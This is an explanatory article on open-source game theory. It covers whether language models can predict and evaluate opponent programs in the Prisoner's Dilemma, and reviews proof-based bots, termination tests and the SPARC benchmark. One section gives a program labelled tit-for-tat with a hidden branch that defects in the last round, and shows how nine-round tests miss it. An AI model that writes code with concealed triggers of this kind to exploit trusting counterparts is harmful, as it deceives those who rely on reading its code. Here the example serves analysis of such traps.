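# How reliably language models predict and evaluate the behavior of opponent programs

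## Games in which programs are read before they play

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and the programs then play against each other. Each program may receive the other's source code, so these games are also called open-source games. Visible code lets a player cooperate with exactly those opponents that will cooperate in return, provided the player or its program correctly judges what the code will do. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, almost entirely in theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models have made experiments possible, because a model can both write a program for the game and read the opponent's. A model in the second role is called the *reader*, and the program it judges is the *opponent program*. Cooperation of this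 kind can be no more reliable than the reader's judgment.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the traditional payoffs, with player 1's points first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
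| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written T = 5, the temptation to defect; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Two self-interested players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

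In the repeated form, the same two players meet for a number of rounds, often ten, and add up their points. Cooperation becomes possible through reciprocity, because a player can answer a defection in later rounds. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made this famous, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reproduces one of them. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat. In the ten-round matches of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), it cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's previous move. Another fixed strategy in those matches, the constant cooperator, cooperates in every round. When both players know which round is the last, however, a defection in that round goes unpunished.

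### Submitting programs instead of moves

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can cooperate even in a single round if they submit programs that can read each other. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's choice is a program. If U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's payoff when programs p₁ and p₂ run against each other, the pair is a program equilibrium when U₁(p, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every program p that player 1 could have submitted, and the same holds for player 2. Every program has to produce a move, so Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows programs that never halt, and assigns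 them a default move such as D.

Tennenholtz's one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back further, to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. In the ordinary game, player 1 could then switch to defecting and get 5, because player 2's move would stay the same. Here, player 1 can only switch by submitting a different program. The texts then no longer match, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. The same is true for player 2, so neither player can gain by changing programs alone.

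The same device works in other games too. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least their floor, the lowest payoff the other players can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1. Readable code does not guarantee cooperation, however, because mutual defection also gives each player 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

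The exact-copy program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never gets the sucker's payoff. However, it cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own exactly. If two programmers both write it, but one names a variable differently or leaves an extra blank line, both programs defect and each gets 1. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expected a population of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". They considered adding a list of acceptable programs but found this a poor solution, because someone has to decide beforehand, outside the program, which opponents to include.

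Programs that search for a proof about their opponent, or that simulate it, can cooperate with opponents written differently. A language model can also make this possible, because it can recognise tit-for-tat written in many different ways, but it introduces errors. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), in which a model interprets strategies written in plain language, describes this recognition as "graded and robust to paraphrase, at the price of classification noise". An equality test avoids such misreadings, but it can be useless when programs are written differently.

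### What a reader can get wrong

A reader may have to predict an opponent program's moves or evaluate the program as a whole. A *prediction* is a claim about the moves the program makes against one specified program, such as "against a constant cooperator it plays C ten times." An *evaluation* is a judgment about the program's general character, such as that it is a *conditional cooperator*, which cooperates with those who cooperate with it and defects against the rest.

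Correctly predicting a program's moves against one opponent may not be enough to evaluate it. Against a constant cooperator, tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds, as do another constant cooperator and a program that cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects. A reader could predict all three perfectly and still not know which it can exploit or which will forgive a mistake. To tell them apart, it has to work out what each would do against an opponent that defects. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's benchmark, SPARC, tests predictions of whether a program cooperates in all ten rounds with a constant cooperator. From the scores, they argue that visible code is a viable basis for coordination, because an agent that can tell whether an opponent is conditionally cooperative can then reciprocate. That argument depends on agents being able to evaluate programs, but SPARC scores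 only predictions of play against a single opponent.

Errors also differ in direction. *False trust* is predicting that a program will cooperate when it will defect, and *false suspicion* is predicting that it will defect when it will cooperate. In one round with the payoffs above, a player who cooperates out of false trust gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. False suspicion can lose the player more points. If the suspected program is a conditional cooperator that correctly reads the suspicious player's program, it defects too, and both players get 1 instead of 3. Overall accuracy does not separate the two errors, so two readers with the same accuracy may differ greatly in usefulness.

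### Who does the reading, and when

Experiments on visible programs place the reading at different points, and success at one point is weak evidence about another.

In the simplest arrangement, a model reads its opponent's program and then chooses a move. Glass's tournaments come close to this. The model receives two written strategies, applies one to the other, and decides whether to share a sum of money or take all of it, so any misreading directly affects the decision.

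In some games, a model reads the opponent's code and then writes its own program, which plays without further help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran repeated program games of this kind. Before each new match, the model saw the program its opponent had submitted for the previous match, but the opponent was free to replace it. A model may therefore do badly because it misread the code, planned poorly, wrote a bug, or read a program that the opponent had since replaced.

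A model's win rate in a tournament where it can read its opponents' code does not measure how well it reads. In an experiment from *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), three models of that year competed at Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. Each model could open its opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds and won 53.2%, while GPT-5 opened it in only 12.8% and won 74.6%. Three models are too few to establish a relation between how often a model opens the code and how often it wins, and GPT-5 was also the strongest of the three at this game when the code was hidden.

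Having an opponent's code helps some models more than others. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), each model reconstructed an opponent's program from its observed behavior, then was given that reconstruction to help it write a counter-program. The weaker models, which struggled to write an effective counter-program without the reconstruction, gained the most.

The reading can also happen while the programs run. The submitted program receives the opponent's current source code and inspects it by rules its author fixed before seeing that code. These rules may be crude text searches. *The Darwin Game*, a contestant's account of a tournament between bots, describes a bot that simulated its opponent only if the opponent's source contained at most two opening parentheses, because a longer program might be slow or contain a trap for simulators. In one of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's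 experiments, the prompt suggested that programs count the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" in the opponent's code. A program can also parse the code into its grammatical structure and examine the branches, or it could send the code to a language model and act on the answer. Glass considers this last design the natural next step and credits it to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, but the prompts they print suggest pattern matching and Python's parser and don't mention calling a model.

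In their results, the models kept responding to the opponent's code when writing their programs, but the programs largely stopped reading it. They traced how much the text of the opponent's code influenced each submitted program as it ran, and found that this influence was highest in the first match and then fell sharply. Yet GPT-4o, their judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. Testing those programs' inspection rules would therefore have revealed little about what the models understood.

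### A program that defects in round 10

The following program for a ten-round match carries the label of tit-for-tat and contains one extra condition.

```
def tit_for_tat(my_history, opp_history):
    if len(opp_history) > 8:
        return "D"
    if len(opp_history) == 0:
        return "C"
    return opp_history[-1]
```

The last line returns the opponent's most recent move, as tit-for-tat should. The first condition returns D once the record holds more than 8 of the opponent's moves. This is a *hidden branch*, code that defects under a condition a reader is likely to miss, and its *trigger* is the length of the record. The match against a constant cooperator runs as follows.

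| Round | Moves on record | Longer than 8? | Program plays | Points (program, cooperator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 2 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 3 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | 4 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 6 | 5 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 7 | 6 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 8 | 7 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 9 | 8 | no | C | 3, 3 |
| 10 | 9 | yes | D | 5, 0 |

The program finishes with 32 points and the cooperator with 27. If the program had actually played tit-for-tat, both would have finished with 30. A tit-for-tat opponent would do no better than the constant cooperator, because there is no eleventh round in which it could retaliate.

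A reader that relies on the label will expect tit-for-tat and predict ten rounds of cooperation. Most of the code is consistent with that prediction. A nine-round trial match would be too, because the branch runs only when the record holds more than eight moves, and at the start of round 9 it holds exactly eight. Testing more opponents over nine rounds would not expose the branch, because the trigger depends only on the number of moves on record.

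A careful reader that notices the condition can still miscount by one. If it counts only eight moves on record in round 10, it concludes that the branch never runs and falls into false trust. If it instead counts the current round as part of the record, it expects defection in rounds 9 and 10. Asked whether the program cooperates in all ten rounds, it answers no, which is correct on a yes-or-no test, but the mistake still loses points in play. The best reply to the actual program is to cooperate through round 8 and defect in the last two rounds, which earns 30 points. A reader that expects defection in round 9 will start its own in round 8 and earn 28. If the program's author had written 9 in place of 8, the program would cooperate throughout, and the same miscount would lead to false suspicion, a prediction that the program defects in round 10.

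Searching the code for text does no better here. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also suggested in their prompt checking whether the opponent's code contains `len(opp_history)`. That search would flag this program, but it would also flag an honest tit-for-tat that uses the same expression to check for round 1.

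## Programs that reason about or simulate each other

A reader can miss the hidden branch in round 10, but anyone who runs that program for ten rounds will see the defection. Opponent programs that choose a move by predicting what the other program will do are harder to check. They may run the other program's code or search for a mathematical proof about it. When two such programs play each other, each move depends on the other, and following the code step by step may never produce an answer.

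### What logic rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. This is called the halting problem. For any computation X, someone can write an opponent program that first runs X and then cooperates. If the rules treat a program that never stops as defecting, this opponent cooperates exactly when X stops. Predicting every program's move would therefore require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm, including a language model, can do.

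Rice's theorem (1953) extends the limit to evaluations. Under the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A semantic property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Being a conditional cooperator and behaving exactly like tit-for-tat are both such properties.

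Both theorems are about a single procedure that has to be right about every program, so a reader can still be right about a particular one. For example, proving that a constant cooperator always cooperates takes one line, because the program has only one instruction. A reader can also answer "unknown" when it cannot decide, as software verification tools do.

A limit on running time removes the obstacle in principle. Tennenholtz's loop-free programs always stop, so running one against a known opponent gives a correct prediction. A complete evaluation can also be finite. In a ten-round match, a deterministic program that sees only the record of moves can face at most 1,023 different sequences of opponent moves, and a reader could check them all. There is one sequence (the empty record) before round 1, two before round 2, and so on up to 512 before round 10. A program that receives its opponent's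 source code cannot be checked this way, because it could receive infinitely many different programs.

### Two programs that simulate each other

The simplest way to use an opponent's code is to run it and copy the result.

```
def copy_move(opponent):
    return opponent(copy_move)
```

Against a constant cooperator, the simulated opponent returns C, so this program plays C. Against a constant defector, it plays D. Against its own copy, the following happens:

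1. Program A runs program B to find out what B will play.
2. Inside that simulation, B runs A to find out what A will play.
3. Inside that second simulation, A runs B again, and so on.

If each program runs the other to choose its move, no call ever returns. On a real computer the programs run out of memory or time, and the rules of the game then decide the result. If the default move is D, both players get 1, even though each program would have cooperated with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues say they focus on programs that use proofs because of this regress.

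### Simulation that stops at random

"Robust Program Equilibrium" (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) proposed a fix called the ε-grounded Fair Bot. This program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move.

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return opponent(fair_bot)
```

Two copies still start simulating each other, but at each level the chain stops with probability ε. The level that stops returns C and every level above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate wherever the chain stops.

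The chain stops at the nth call if the first n − 1 calls continue and the nth stops, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, so the expected depth is 1/ε calls. With ε = 0.1, a chain takes 10 calls on average, and the chance that it needs more than 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a whole match takes about 20 calls on average.

A smaller ε makes the simulation longer, but a larger one gives more points to defectors. A constant defector against this program gets 5 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. At ε = 0.1 it averages 1.4, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. At ε = 0.01 it averages only 1.04, but a chain then takes 100 calls on average.

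In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, two copies form a program equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3 when the temptation payoff is 4. With a temptation payoff of 5, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1/3. Above that limit, an opponent can average more than 3 by defecting some of the time.

### DupocBot and Löb's theorem

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do. A formal proof is a string of symbols that follows fixed rules, so a computer can check it mechanically. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. In outline it reads:

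```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DupocBot) == C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `proof_search` checks whether each string of up to k characters is a valid proof of the quoted statement. The search is finite, so DupocBot always stops. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot also never gets the sucker's payoff, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates.

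The limit on proof length, k, can decide the result. Critch and colleagues show this with the mirror-image program CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot with k = 10 cooperates and gets a payoff of 0, because no proof of the defection fits into ten characters. With k = 1 billion, it finds a proof and defects.

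Barasz and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when the proof search has no length limit, and Critch and colleagues showed the same for a large enough k. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates. This seems circular, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. The argument for cooperation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy."

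1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k characters. DupocBot's search then finds it, and DupocBot cooperates. So if P has such a proof, P is true.
2. Step 1 uses only the program's code, so the formal system can go through the same reasoning. It therefore proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem states that a system which proves this sentence also proves P itself.
4. Both copies find the proof of P, and both cooperate.

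In step 3, the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P" because DupocBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation. A system of this kind cannot prove the corresponding sentence for every statement it can express, even though the sentence seems obvious for any statement.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P." If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable. The theorem assumes the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Together these give "if L is provable, then P", which is L. The system has now proved L, so it can prove that L is provable, and P follows.

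This reasoning leaves out the length limit, but DupocBot finds the proof only if it fits within k characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, and under the adapted theorem two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for their proof system but do not compute it, so a reader can't tell from the theorem alone whether two copies of DupocBot with k = 10,000 will cooperate.

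Leaving the length limit aside, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that DupocBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded Fair Bot. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that Fair Bot cooperates. Fair Bot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. So if Fair Bot's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

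### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D swapped throughout, including in the statement it tries to prove. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two play each other. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem for a specific proof system, which extends ordinary arithmetic with one symbol for each move and treats the two symbols alike.

In this system, swapping the symbols C and D turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Making the same swap throughout the match turns DupocBot facing CupodBot into CupodBot facing DupocBot. The two programs must therefore play opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used so far, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. This holds for every k.

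CupodBot cooperates, but no proof of this fits within DupocBot's limit, so DupocBot defects. CupodBot can't find a proof of that defection either. A reader who evaluates DupocBot as a conditional cooperator is therefore wrong about this match, because DupocBot defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the argument in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines, while the authors designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems. The kernel would reject any proof in which a model made a mistake, but people still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the intended game.

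### Why these programs are hard to read

"Cooperate if and only if you would" fairly summarizes several of these programs. When both players follow that rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it. Which one occurs depends on how each program resolves this circular dependence, which the summary doesn't specify. Policies written in prose have the same problem.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Result when two copies meet |
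|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | Runs the opponent and copies its move | Neither finishes; both defect if the default is D |
| ε-grounded Fair Bot | Does the same, but sometimes stops and cooperates | Both cooperate |
| DupocBot, large k | Cooperates only if it finds a proof of cooperation | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot, large k | Defects only if it finds a proof of defection | Both defect |

The last two results are the opposite of what one might expect from reading the code. Two copies of CupodBot defect, even though CupodBot cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem works in the same way with C and D exchanged. With a very small k, such as 10, no proof is short enough, so two copies of DupocBot defect and two copies of CupodBot cooperate.

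Tracing the code isn't a practical way to determine what these programs do. A trace of two plain simulators never ends. A trace of DupocBot ends in principle, but even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters to check. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs do instead of running the searches, and a reader of the code would have to find a similar argument or recall one from the literature.

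Specialists have made mistakes with such arguments. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, so a reader who took its code at face value would wrongly trust it. If the statement is provable, DIMCID defects, and the statement is then true because DIMCID does not cooperate. Löb's theorem says that a statement is provable if one can prove that its provability implies its truth, so DIMCID finds a proof and defects.

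A small change in a threshold can also determine whether two different programs cooperate. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, refuses to cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* analyses a version that cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded Fair Bot with ε = 0.1 defects against a constant defector 90% of the time. If θ is 0.85, PrudentBot and Fair Bot both cooperate. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and Fair Bot then defects 90% of the time.

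For some pairs of programs, the outcome is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search, which has the same limit, will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

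Duclaux and colleagues show that such proofs aren't always available, using another program that searches for a proof that it will defect and cooperates if it finds one. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system. The search therefore fails and the program defects, so the statement is true but has no proof within the limit. Of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs, 9 are undecided because of questions about failed searches, and the correct answer for a reader in those cases is "unknown".

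### Tests of whether models can predict termination

Recognizing that two programs will simulate each other forever requires judging whether a program terminates. Two studies measure how well language models do this for ordinary programs.

Sultan and colleagues tested language models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least some inputs. The programs averaged about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Each model had to say whether a program always stops or can run forever, or answer that it could not tell. If the model answered that the program can run forever, it also had to prove it with a graph that traces an endless path through the code. A verification tool then checked the graph.

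The table gives the results for single answers. For each kind of verdict a model gives, F1 combines the share of those verdicts that are correct with the share of programs fitting that verdict that the model identifies. A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the share of correct "can run forever" verdicts whose graph passed the check.

| Model | F1, always stops | F1, can run forever | Valid proofs |
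|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

The two best models were almost always right about whether a program stops, but more than half of their proofs failed. Formatting errors explain little of this, since GPT-5 made none. The check may have been somewhat too strict, because Sultan and colleagues used one checking tool, whereas the competition accepts a proof if any of several tools confirms it. On 40 short programs with at most two inputs, 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's graphs were valid at the first attempt, so longer or more complex code seems to cause most of the difficulty. When the model only had to state which inputs make those programs run forever, it succeeded 87% of the time.

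A correct verdict without a valid proof may be enough for a model that chooses its own move. But if a program like DupocBot asked a model for the proof and checked it, the program would defect whenever the proof failed, even if the model had judged the opponent correctly. Its only errors would be defections against opponents that would have cooperated.

The competition's scoring also penalizes some errors more than others. A correct "always stops" earns 2 points, a correct "can run forever" with a valid proof earns 1, and "unknown" earns 0. Wrongly reporting that a program can run forever loses 16 points, and wrongly reporting that it always stops loses 32. With a single answer per program, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 out of a possible 4,079. When Sultan and colleagues took ten answers per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown", its score rose to 2,895. The same rule raised GPT-5's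 score from 3,211 to 3,520, second only to the competition's winning tool, PROTON, which scored 3,685. Scores fell as programs became longer, and GPT-5 failed on 15% of the programs in the main group of multi-threaded code, in which several parts run at the same time.

In the other study, *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) tested its own model, also called CWM, which was trained partly on records of running programs. The team translated C programs into Python and kept 115 that always stop and 115 that can run forever. For each program, a model had to either answer that it always stops or name an input on which it doesn't. Without step-by-step reasoning, CWM scored 0.37 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.49, both below the 0.5 that always answering "stops" would score. With step-by-step reasoning, both scored 0.94.

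The team expected the task to be difficult and advises caution about the result. The programs are small and self-contained, and half of them can run forever, which is rare in practice. The scoring is also lenient. If a program can run forever on some input, a model gets credit for naming any input that keeps the program running for more than five seconds, even if the program would eventually stop on that input.

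All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A perfect score on termination would suggest that a model can recognize the regress between two plain simulators, but not that it can predict DupocBot's move. DupocBot always stops, so the difficulty is working out what it returns. Neither study tested models on programs that simulate each other or search for proofs about each other. The 69 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues have settled could serve as the answer key for such a test, with the programs renamed so that a model can't recall the published results.

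## The benchmark of Prisoner's Dilemma programs

SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation) tests language models on programs written to play games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave twelve models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked one yes-or-no question about each program. The best model, o4-mini, answered up to 88% correctly, and they concluded that language models can understand strategic code. The scores are good evidence that models of that generation could follow one path through an ordinary program, but much weaker evidence that they could identify what kind of opponent they were facing.

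### The programs and the question

The programs in SPARC come from the Axelrod Python library, an open-source collection of strategies from Axelrod's tournaments and later research. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, counts 239 strategies in version 4.12.0 of the library, so SPARC seems to include every strategy in that version. The programs range from 23 to 278 lines, with an average of 76.

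Some of the strategies are elaborate. Omega TFT plays tit-for-tat, but it cooperates twice in a row to break a cycle of retaliation, and it defects for the rest of the match if the opponent's moves look too random. DBS builds a model of its opponent from the moves so far and searches five moves ahead. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 looks up its move in a table produced by automated training. Of the 239 programs, 154 are deterministic (they always respond to the same history in the same way) and 85 are stochastic (they use random numbers).

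To find the correct answers, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each program for ten rounds against a constant cooperator. A program counts as cooperative only if it plays C in all ten rounds, so a program that defects only in round 9 gets the same label as one that always defects. They chose ten rounds to catch programs that cooperate at first and defect later. The test would catch the hidden branch in round 10 described earlier.

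These programs are simpler than DupocBot or the ε-grounded Fair Bot because they never inspect their opponent's source code. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy for the repeated game as a rule that takes the two players' past moves and gives a probability of cooperating. The circular dependence between two programs that predict each other therefore cannot arise. SPARC also fixes the opponent's moves in advance, so the reader only has to work out what the program does when the opponent plays C every time.

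### Three versions of the code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner worried that a model might answer from a program's name or comments without analysing the code, so they tested each program in three versions. The original version keeps the library's names. For the masked version, they removed comments and built-in documentation, and replaced class names such as `TitForTat` with uninformative ones. For the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters, using a tool called Carbon.

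The following example shows the idea with a simplified tit-for-tat and invented replacement names. The original might look like this:

```
class TitForTat:
    def strategy(self, own_moves, opponent_moves):
        # copy the opponent's last move
        if opponent_moves and opponent_moves[-1] == D:
            return D
        return C
```

After obfuscation it would look like this:

```
class zqk:
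    def wvj(xha, bnf, ytr):
        if ytr and ytr[-1] == D:
            return D
        return C
```

The two programs behave identically. Carbon left traces of the strategy's name in the text of about 2% of the real programs, too few to affect the scores much.

### Two ways of asking

With the short prompt, which the paper calls zero-shot, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. With the step-by-step prompt, it first wrote out an analysis, then answered in a second message. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, received only the short prompt because they already reason before they answer, so their scores are best compared with the other models' step-by-step scores.

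Most models also received general instructions describing them as experts in game theory and in tracing Python code, with particular skill at distinguishing programs that always cooperate from programs that might defect. For the obfuscated version, the model also received a note that the names were "meaningless and randomly generated" and that it should focus on the structure of the code.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models.

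| Model | Prompt | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Short | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Short | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Short | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Short | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | Short | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | Step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
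| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Short | 56.4 | 58.1 | 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Step by step | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the largest difference. It raised every model's score on every version of the code. On the original code, Mistral Small's score rose from 40.2% to 79.7%, slightly above what the much stronger GPT-4.1 scored when it had to answer immediately. A designer who lets a model judge an opponent program should therefore let the model reason before it answers, especially if it is small.

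With the short prompt, some models did better on masked code and others did worse, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found no statistically significant difference overall.

The paper also describes the effect of obfuscation as minor, which is fair for the strongest models but less so for the rest. All ten models prompted to reason step by step scored lower on obfuscated code than on the original. Their average fell from 82.5% to 76.3%, or about a third more errors. GPT-4.1 lost only 1.3 points, while GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family, lost 13.3. Almost all of the average loss appeared between the masked and obfuscated versions, so removing comments and class names cannot explain it. The smaller models apparently relied on variable and function names, even though they were told in a note to ignore them.

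### What a score of 88% means

A score of 88% corresponds to about 29 wrong answers. The published percentages fit a total of 241 programs better than 239. For example, 212 correct answers out of 241 give 88.0%, whereas 210 out of 239 give 87.9% and 211 give 88.3%. The Axelrod Python library changes between versions, which may explain the mismatch. Its *Classification of strategies* now lists 243 strategies, 88 of them stochastic.

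If the programs were a random sample from a larger population of similar programs, the 95% confidence interval for o4-mini's accuracy on masked code would be about 83% to 91%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the strategies are variants of tit-for-tat, and a model that misreads one variant may well misread others. With this much uncertainty, the benchmark can't rank the best models, since o4-mini answered 212 programs correctly on masked code, DeepSeek-V3 211 and GPT-4.1 Mini 210.

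Judging whether 88% is a good score also requires knowing what a reader would score by giving the same answer every time. The paper doesn't report this figure or the share of programs that count as cooperative, but Mistral Small's lowest score, 40.2%, gives a rough idea. If 60% of the programs were cooperative, a reader that always said "yes" would score 60%, one that always said "no" would score 40%, and one that guessed at random would score somewhere in between. So unless Mistral Small's answers tended to be the reverse of the truth, one of the two labels must cover roughly 60% of the programs or more, and always giving that label would score at least about 60%.

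If always giving the more common label is correct for 60% of the programs, o4-mini makes about 70% fewer errors than that constant answer, with an error rate of 12% instead of 40%. If the more common label covered 75% of the programs, o4-mini would make only about 50% fewer errors, and Qwen 2.5 (7B) with step-by-step reasoning would do no better than the constant answer on the original code. Running the programs and counting the labels would show how common each label is.

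The paper also doesn't report false trust and false suspicion separately. Suppose that 145 of 241 programs cooperate throughout and 96 defect at least once. With 29 errors, the reader would score 88% whether all of them were false trust, which would mean accepting 30% of the programs that defect, or all were false suspicion, which would mean rejecting 20% of the programs that cooperate. The share of defectors among the opponents also affects how much a player should trust a verdict of "cooperative", so a score from this library may not carry over to another group of opponents.

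### Programs that use random numbers

Models were significantly less accurate on stochastic programs than on deterministic ones. The labels may be part of the reason. A program that cooperates with 95% probability in each round cooperates in all ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a single ten-round run determines the label, even a model that understands the program perfectly can do no better than predict cooperation in every round, and it will be wrong about 40% of the time.

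Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't say how many times they ran each stochastic program or how they combined the results of any repeated runs. If they required cooperation in every one of many runs, the label for this program would almost certainly be "no". But the prompt asked whether the opponent *will* cooperate in all the rounds, and a reader could reasonably take that as asking for the more likely outcome, in which case the answer would be "yes".

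Some programs that use random numbers still have a clear label. A program that cooperates with a probability of 50% in each round has less than a 0.1% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so "no" is a safe answer. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random, but a constant cooperator never defects, so generous tit-for-tat always cooperates in this test. A reader that answers "no" because it sees a call to `random` would misread generous tit-for-tat.

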